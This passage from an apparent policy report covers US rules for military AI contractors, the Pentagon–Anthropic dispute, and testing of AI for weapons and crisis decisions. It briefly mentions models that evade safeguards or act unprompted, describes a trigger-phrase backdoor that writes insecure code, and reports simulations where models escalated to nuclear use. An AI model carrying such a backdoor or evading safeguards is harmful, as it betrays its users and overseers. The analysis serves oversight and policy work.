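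Representative Ronny Jackson proposed guidance on insider threats at AI contractors. The proposal, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), would have the Pentagon recommend staff vetting, access controls and monitoring, but states that contractors do not have to adopt any of them. Such guidance would spread good practice, but it would not give officials grounds to withhold payment from contractors that ignored it.

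By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the 2027 defense authorization bill (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026). On 8 December the House committee released what it called the final text, but the Senate wanted to combine the bill with other legislation, including temporary government funding (Smith, *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*, 2026). The versions that the two chambers published that day still differed (Aviation Week, *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain*, 2026). The December text keeps a pilot programme from June for automated tools that monitor the security of AI systems' data (U.S. House of Representatives, *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026). Congress has passed a defense authorization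 act every year since 1961, so some version will probably become law.

### The Banks–Gillibrand bill

In October 2026, Senators Gillibrand, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, proposed more specific duties for the largest AI suppliers. Their Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act would apply to companies whose AI deals with the department are worth $100 million or more, subject to further conditions. The Secretary would have 180 days to issue the regulations.

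According to Vincent, the companies would have to tell the department about their security practices, who has access to the model weights and training, suspected security incidents, and past cases in which a model evaded safeguards or acted without being asked. At least every 90 days, each company would have to certify that this information was still accurate and complete. It would have 72 hours after discovery to report a national security incident such as the theft of weights, and seven days to report a material vulnerability or concerning behaviour by a model.

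The regular certificates could be the strongest part of the bill. A company that hid a theft would have to keep signing false statements, and each could become evidence in a False Claims Act case if the department made certification a condition of payment. A senior manager would also have to ask several times a year whether the records were right.

The seven-day limit is weaker than it sounds because it runs from when the company discovers that an issue is material. A company that investigates slowly, or decides that a strange event is unimportant, has longer to report. Even so, the rule would probably have covered OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, which California's AI safety law did not require the company to report.

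The $100 million threshold could also be hard to apply. The 2025 contracts were worth "up to" $200 million, so a supplier might reach the threshold if the department counted the maximum value but not if it counted only the money spent. Contract value is easy to check, but it has little to do with how dangerous a model is. Under this bill, a start-up with a $20 million contract and a very capable model would have no duty to report the theft of its weights.

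Like the FRONTIER Act, the bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. According to Fox's *Sen. Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs*, Banks has also worked on insider-threat reporting through the annual defense bill, which is a more reliable route than a separate vote.

### Whether any duty depends on a test

None of these measures sets a test score at which a duty begins. Section 1513 comes close by giving priority to the most capable systems, but it directs the Secretary to identify them from risk assessments and threat reports. The Banks–Gillibrand duties depend on the size of the contract. Capability tests also do not measure a system's tendency to evade safeguards or act without permission.

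An earlier Gillibrand bill ties a reporting duty more directly to capability. The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), introduced in June, would require suppliers of frontier models to report any "materially increased capability for cyber offense" they had not already disclosed. It also lists capabilities related to chemical or biological weapons. PolicyRisk, a bill tracker, says the duty would apply to both existing and new contracts, and that suppliers would have 72 hours or seven days to report, depending on the incident. The bill had no cosponsors.

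OpenAI could hardly deny that the jump from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra on the Zero Energy range was material. A rise from 40% to 55% on another test would be much easier to dispute, because the bill gives no number for what counts as material. The supplier would only have to report a material increase, and the bill would not automatically require it to protect the weights better.

The department could create that requirement without a new statute. The NSA, which is part of the department, already decides which models cross the classified cyber threshold. The regulations under section 1513 could require the strictest protection for the weights of any model with that label. The executive order behind the label rules out a mandatory licence, but this duty would come from a contract the developer chose to sign. The developer would still need to know the threshold early enough to build the protections,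 and the NSA would need access to the model before the department bought it.

### The dispute with Anthropic

Suppliers can also set conditions in contracts, and in 2026 the department and Anthropic fought over who should decide how Claude could be used. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement. The department wanted to be allowed to use the model for any lawful purpose.

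In February the department gave Anthropic a deadline to agree. It threatened either to cancel Anthropic's contract and label the company a supply-chain risk, or to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defense. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had repeatedly raised ethical concerns about unchecked government use of AI, according to *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (Grantham-Philips, 2026). Anthropic refused to give up the two restrictions. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using its products, and the department applied the supply-chain label.

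The department argued that the law and accountable officials should decide how the armed forces use a tool they have bought. A commander can't negotiate with a supplier during an operation, and a developer that can change or switch off its model might do so at a critical moment. The department also said it had no plans for the two uses that worried Anthropic.

Anthropic answered that current models were not reliable enough to control weapons without human involvement. On surveillance, it argued that AI can combine scattered records, each legal to collect, into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life. Existing law did not anticipate this, so a promise to act lawfully would not prevent it. The company also pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, since one was based on Anthropic being a danger to national security and another on Claude being essential to national security.

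In March, a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that they were probably retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. But an appeals court upheld the blacklisting in September, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The department's May agreements with other companies allow "lawful operational use". Vincent reported in October that the dispute was continuing.

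The department has a good reason not to buy a model on terms it dislikes, and the May agreements show that it had other suppliers. A blacklist can also keep other contractors from using the model in their military work, so a developer that objects to a contract term now risks losing their business as well as the contract. That pressure could help enforce a security clause, but it could also discourage a developer from telling the department that its model is unsafe for a particular use.

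### Chinese open-weight models

A buyer can also use contracts to exclude a product made by a developer it never deals with. For example, the government could bar Chinese open-weight models from federal contract work. An American company can download such a model and build a product on it without contacting the developer.

Such a ban would depend on where a model comes from, so it would exclude a weak Chinese model and allow a more dangerous American one. The best argument for judging models by origin is that tests cannot rule out a hidden instruction. A developer could train a model to write insecure code only when it sees a particular phrase, and a tester who didn't know the phrase would probably never trigger the behaviour. The argument against a complete ban is that a contractor can run an open-weight model on its own computers, without sending any data to China, and can check the code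 the model produces. A ban could also raise costs for small contractors that would otherwise use a free model.

Enforcement would be difficult because anyone can modify an open-weight model and sell it under another name. A contractor using a coding assistant may not know which model it runs on. The government faced a similar problem when Congress restricted equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE in 2018, and it required contractors to declare whether they used that equipment. A declaration about AI would need to cover the models a product was built from, and software suppliers would have to give contractors that information. The rule would also need to define "contract work" so that a company building a federal database with an American model would know whether it could use a Chinese one for its payroll.

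### Where a contract stops

A purchasing rule binds only companies that want to sell. For a developer that earns $20 billion a year, a one-year, $200 million contract is 1% of revenue, and the developer may give up the contract rather than rebuild its security. Chinese developers that publish their weights can ignore the rule. The blacklisting of Anthropic also weakened the department's contractual hold over one of the leading developers. When the government wanted to restrict Anthropic's models in June, it used export controls.

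The Pentagon can also excuse a supplier from security requirements. CMMC allows waivers, and section 1513 requires the Secretary to consider the downsides of delay. Officials under pressure to use the best model quickly have a reason to accept a supplier's promise to improve security later. Even the Anthropic ban was not applied consistently, since the NSA kept using the company's Mythos models. In the 1990s, agencies could insist on a basic Orange Book rating because most vendors offered one, but a department that wants a particular AI model may have no equivalent.

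Congress could make waivers harder to hide by requiring the department to report each one, with the reason and an expiry date. Most of the report could be classified. Waivers of requirements that protect against the theft of weights should be the rarest, since the people harmed by a stolen model may have no connection to the contract and no say in whether the department enforces it.

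## Testing AI for weapons and military decisions

A supplier can guard a model's weights well and still sell the armed forces a model that gives bad advice in combat. Armed forces have long-established procedures for deciding whether a weapon is fit to use, and these give officials more power to stop a product than most rules for commercial AI do. But these military procedures were designed for missiles and aircraft, not language models.

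### Four checks before fielding

In the United States, a new weapon normally goes through four checks. Developmental testing determines whether it meets its specification, for instance whether a missile's sensor can recognise a tank at five kilometres. In operational testing, ordinary troops use the weapon in realistic conditions, often against people playing the enemy. Military lawyers assess whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether its users can direct it at military targets. A senior official then decides whether to field it.

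In 1983 Congress created the independent office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, because it did not trust the armed services to judge their own weapons. By law, a major weapons programme can't move to full production until operational testing is complete and the director has reported to Congress. The director has no veto, so the Defense Department can still buy a weapon after a bad report.

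Autonomous weapons face extra requirements under Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It covers weapons that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding. At the second review, they must verify among other things that:

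- commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force"
- tests have assessed the weapon in realistic conditions, including possible enemy action
- engineers can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways
- someone will monitor changes in its data, use and surroundings that could cause failures
- lawyers have completed their review.

The review does not apply to weapons that attack only targets an operator has selected. It also does not cover some supervised systems that defend bases, ships or drones by attacking equipment such as incoming missiles.

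The directive calls for an "acceptable" risk of unintended attacks while the weapon still meets its mission objectives, and an under secretary oversees the setting of minimum thresholds. Because the directive sets no maximum failure rate, two groups of reviewers could reach different decisions on the same test results.

In cases of urgent military need, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review. The waiver doesn't remove the separate duties to test the weapon and review its legality, but fewer officials outside the service that wants the weapon will check whether those duties have been met. Congress responded in the 2026 defense act with a section on notification of waivers, which AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* summarises.

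Outsiders know little about how the reviews work in practice. Human Rights Watch (2023) urged the department to make them transparent and to limit waivers. DefenseScoop (2023) asked officials over several months how the department was carrying out the reviews, but they did not answer.

The rules may also be changing. On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. It is unclear whether the department met the 3 September deadline. Senator Ruben Gallego warned Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risks of a rapid rewrite and asked how the department would reduce them if the new version compressed testing (Gallego, 2026). The department also wants to use more of these weapons quickly. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*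 (Vincent, 2026) reports that it wants a new command for drones and robots to begin operating by 1 October 2027.

### A smaller test office

In May 2025 Hegseth cut the operational test office from 94 staff to 46 and ended its contractor support. The department said the office duplicated work done elsewhere and the cut would save more than $300 million a year. The office still has the duties Congress gave it by law.

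The test office's workload may grow. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that a Senate committee's draft of the 2027 defense act would write the review process for autonomous weapons into law. The office would have to ensure that these weapons work as expected against an enemy who adapts. Yet the Pentagon's budget request for the same year would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. If the office can examine only a few systems properly, a legal duty to test will do little to ensure that the others work.

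### Why general-purpose models are hard to test this way

A missile has a specification that tells testers what counts as failure, but a general-purpose language model will attempt almost any request, and nobody can list everything officers might ask it. Directive 3000.09 provides for extra testing of each new "operating state" that a software change creates. That is practical for a weapon with a few dozen states, such as searching, tracking and firing, but a language model could behave differently with each new combination of prompt, documents and tools.

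Models also change after they are tested. NSPM-11 tries to control this by requiring contracts to bar suppliers from materially modifying a system without the government's knowledge and approval. This would keep the tested version in use. But the memorandum also calls for the newest models to be available "without delay", and each new model needs its own test, so the department cannot keep a stable model and also have the latest one.

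Realistic test data are scarce because wars are rare and much of what happens in them is secret. The available records can also be wrong. *Military AI as ‘Abnormal’ Technology* (Sullivan, 2026) cites military researchers who found that misidentification caused about half of all incidents of civilian harm between 2007 and 2012. If testers used old strike reports as an answer key, a model could score well by repeating the mistakes in them.

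An enemy will also look for the model's weaknesses. If the enemy learns that the model treats trucks with large antennas as military, it can remove the antennas from its own trucks. An error rate measured before the war would no longer apply. To address this, the directive requires tests against "adaptive adversaries", but testers can only imitate the tricks they think of.

Finally, the directive excludes systems that are not weapons. A model that recommends a target to an officer, who then orders the strike, probably needs no senior review, even if the officer accepts every recommendation. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, proposes closing this gap by treating the kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right. The directive also excludes cyber capabilities, so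 an AI agent that attacks enemy networks would not need senior review either.

### A pass mark for a model that advises on targets

Callahan (2025), in *The Practical Role of ‘Test and Evaluation’ in Military AI*, describes an AI system that monitors a convoy of identical pickup trucks, a type that both civilians and fighters use. The law of armed conflict requires attackers to distinguish civilians from fighters. Callahan proposes testing the system on thousands of similarly ambiguous cases. He works for Scale AI, which sells AI testing to the Pentagon.

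Suppose a language model uses drone images and intelligence reports to classify 2,000 trucks, of which 100 belong to fighters and 1,900 to civilians. If it classifies 95% of each group correctly, it flags 95 of the fighters' trucks and 95 civilian ones. Half of its recommendations are wrong, even though a vendor could truthfully advertise it as 95% accurate.

An officer reviews each recommendation, which helps if the officer has time to think. Officers who reject 80% of the wrong recommendations would still approve 19 civilian trucks as targets. If they worked faster and rejected only 40%, they would approve 57. The test therefore has to measure the officers and the model together, at the speed they would work in a war.

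| What the rule must specify | Example |
|---|---|
| Task | Identify fighters' trucks for an officer to review |
| Conditions | Several regions and seasons, with a team that disguises vehicles |
| Error limits | The model flags fewer than 0.1% of civilian trucks and finds at least 80% of fighters' trucks |
| Evidence | 2,995 independent civilian cases without a wrong flag, for 95% confidence |
| Human review | A separate error limit for officers using the model at wartime speed |
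| Volume | A maximum number of recommendations per officer per day |
| Version | One named model, with fixed prompts, tools and data sources |
| Expiry | A new test after an update, a move to another region or a change in enemy tactics |
| Consequence | The unit stops using the model until it passes again |

The figures are illustrative, and choosing real ones would mean deciding how many mistaken attacks are tolerable. The volume limit matters because even a low error rate can cause a lot of harm when there are many targets. Sullivan reports that AI tools helped the Israeli military go from identifying 50 targets a year in Gaza to 100 a day. If 1% of the targets were wrong, mistakes would rise from one every two years to one every day.

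Proportionality is harder to score. Commanders must not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Callahan suggests testing whether a model offers less harmful options, such as a smaller bomb, and whether it advises against a strike when the harm would be excessive. But experienced commanders and lawyers can disagree about what is excessive. A test could use only cases on which a panel agreed, but that would leave out the close calls, where officers are most likely to want advice.

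### What models do in simulated crises

Several studies have tested whether language models make crises worse. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had eight AI agents play fictional countries for 14 simulated days. Each day the agents chose from 27 kinds of action, from sending messages to launching nuclear weapons. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios, and all five escalated in ways that were hard to predict. The models tended to start arms races and, in rare cases, used nuclear weapons.

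That experiment had no human players for comparison. Max Lamparth and colleagues included them in a later study, giving a fictional US-China crisis to 214 national security experts and to language models. The models broadly agreed with the experts but differed on particular choices. The results also depended on which model the researchers used and on whether it answered for a whole team directly or first simulated a discussion among the players.

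The concern also applies to newer models. In 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran 21 nuclear crisis games with three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in about 95% of the games. GPT-5.2 was usually restrained in open-ended games but became much more aggressive when there was a deadline.

For their Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark, CSIS and Scale AI gave seven models 400 scenarios written by experts. They found that some models recommended escalation significantly more often than others. According to Callahan, models were also more likely to recommend escalation for the United States or Britain than for China, Russia or India.

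The more useful finding is how much the models' advice changed with the deadline, the country or the way the researchers asked. These results are not good evidence of how often a model would recommend a nuclear strike to a real commander. The models may have recognised the games as fiction, nobody would die if they chose badly, and most of the models are now out of date.

A regulator could test whether a model's advice is consistent without deciding what the right advice is. Testers could swap the countries' names or reword a scenario, and the rule could require that the recommendation change in no more than, say, 2% of cases. But a model could consistently give reckless advice, so the rule would also need scenarios in which experts agree that force is unjustified, and others in which they agree that it is necessary. Without the second kind, a model that always advised restraint would pass.

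### The benchmarks the Pentagon lacks

Few tests cover AI for weapons and military decisions. CSIS's *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation* counts 8,208 studies of language model benchmarks in 2025, up from 54 in 2022. Only about 2% of all such studies concern defence, and most of those are about cyberattacks or biosecurity. The Pentagon has published AI testing guidelines but has no active collection of benchmarks based on military work.

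CSIS proposes a Defense Benchmarking Suite, to be built jointly by universities, companies, nonprofits and government. It would measure uplift by having people do the same military task with and without AI. The tests would use war games and simulations with poor communications and misleading information, and would judge models more like junior staff officers than like software. This is a good way to test whether a model is useful, but a weaker way to test whether it is safe. Sensible decisions in past crises are less reliable evidence of how a model will act in the next one than they are for an officer, because a model may fail when only a country's name is changed.

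The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* deals more directly with enforcement. It finds that the department "lacks standardized, enforceable AI safety benchmarks", especially for open-ended uses, and relies on pilot projects and supplier-led tests. It recommends testing models before awarding a contract, attacking them in exercises before deployment, and testing them again in service. It proposes adding $10 million to the existing $10 million budget for testing and research. The total would still be small compared with the department's contracts with frontier developers.

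The federation also wants tests of how people and AI work together. In a Pentagon research programme on air combat, test pilots could override an AI pilot, and often did so too early because they distrusted its unfamiliar tactics. Such distrust can make a good system less effective, while too much trust can let a bad one do harm.

Some of this work may already be under way. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the 2026 defense act requires a standardised framework for assessing the AI models the Pentagon uses. NSPM-11 ordered standard test methods for national security AI within 120 days, by 3 October, and allows officials to publish them "where appropriate". If the methods stay secret, outsiders will struggle to judge them, as they do with the NSA's cyber benchmark.

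### Whether military AI needs its own rules

One view is that armed forces already have binding standards, so they don't need new ones for AI. The law of armed conflict applies to every attack, whatever tools the attacker uses, and soldiers who break it can go to prison. Commanders who knew or should have known about their subordinates' crimes and failed to act can also be guilty of them. NSPM-11 keeps commanders accountable for how their units use AI, and the Pentagon made a similar argument in its dispute with Anthropic. Armed forces also have a strong interest in equipment that works, because their own people can die when it fails. Callahan holds a practical version of this view, in which testing provides evidence of whether AI meets the standard set by existing law.

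Sullivan, a law professor at the US Military Academy who writes in a personal capacity, argues that military AI lacks the feedback that corrects civilian technology. When a chatbot invents a legal case, a judge notices, and when a hiring tool discriminates, applicants sue. In war, the people a system harms are often foreign civilians who never learn that AI was involved. Classified records and legal protections for the government make it hard for anyone else to find out.

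Urgency weakens the feedback further. Sullivan points to the Pentagon's AI strategy, under which officials are to treat delay as a greater danger than imperfectly aligned AI. Exercises that don't make meaningful use of AI could also lose funding under the strategy. In Ukraine, a government-backed programme lets foreign companies test weapons at the front without waiting months for permits. This has helped Ukraine get new weapons quickly as it fights an invasion, but its soldiers and civilians suffer the consequences when those weapons fail.

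The law of armed conflict is binding, but it mainly governs the decision to attack and doesn't specify how many tests a model must pass before an officer relies on it. Command responsibility also applies poorly to AI, because a model is not a subordinate who can commit a crime. A commander who reasonably trusted a tested system might not be guilty of any crime, even if its advice led to civilian deaths. Commanders also judge proportionality one strike at a time, so AI that finds ten times as many lawful targets could lead to ten times as much civilian harm without any single strike breaking the law.

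The armed forces want equipment that works, but this leads them to correct some errors more reliably than others. A unit will soon notice if a drone misses enemy tanks, but it may never learn that a truck it destroyed belonged to a farmer, especially if the report recorded a successful strike. Sullivan's argument is therefore strongest for the errors that matter most to the law.

Inspectors and members of Congress can have security clearances, so correction is possible despite secrecy. Sullivan wants stronger reviews before use, by bodies that can work in secret and still hold people to account. The Senate committee's draft would help by creating a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, and by requiring systems to keep records of how they selected targets. It would also ban using AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. The House committee's version left more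 to the Pentagon, and the Arms Control Association considered the Senate text's final passage uncertain.

### International rules

The main binding rule on weapons reviews is Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. It requires countries that have joined the protocol to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful, but it does not prescribe any tests. The United States has never ratified the protocol, although American policy requires similar reviews.

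Efforts to agree on something more specific have not produced a treaty. Countries have discussed autonomous weapons under a UN convention on conventional weapons for more than a decade. The United Nations called in 2023 for a binding agreement by 2026, but Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* reported in July 2026 that countries still disagreed even on how to define the weapons.

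Voluntary commitments have been easier to reach. NATO's AI strategy, revised in 2024, includes principles such as lawfulness and reliability and calls for testing. More than 50 countries have endorsed an American-led declaration from 2023 that supports legal reviews and rigorous testing of military AI. Neither gives one country the right to inspect another's tests. The EU's AI Act is binding, but it excludes systems used only for military purposes.
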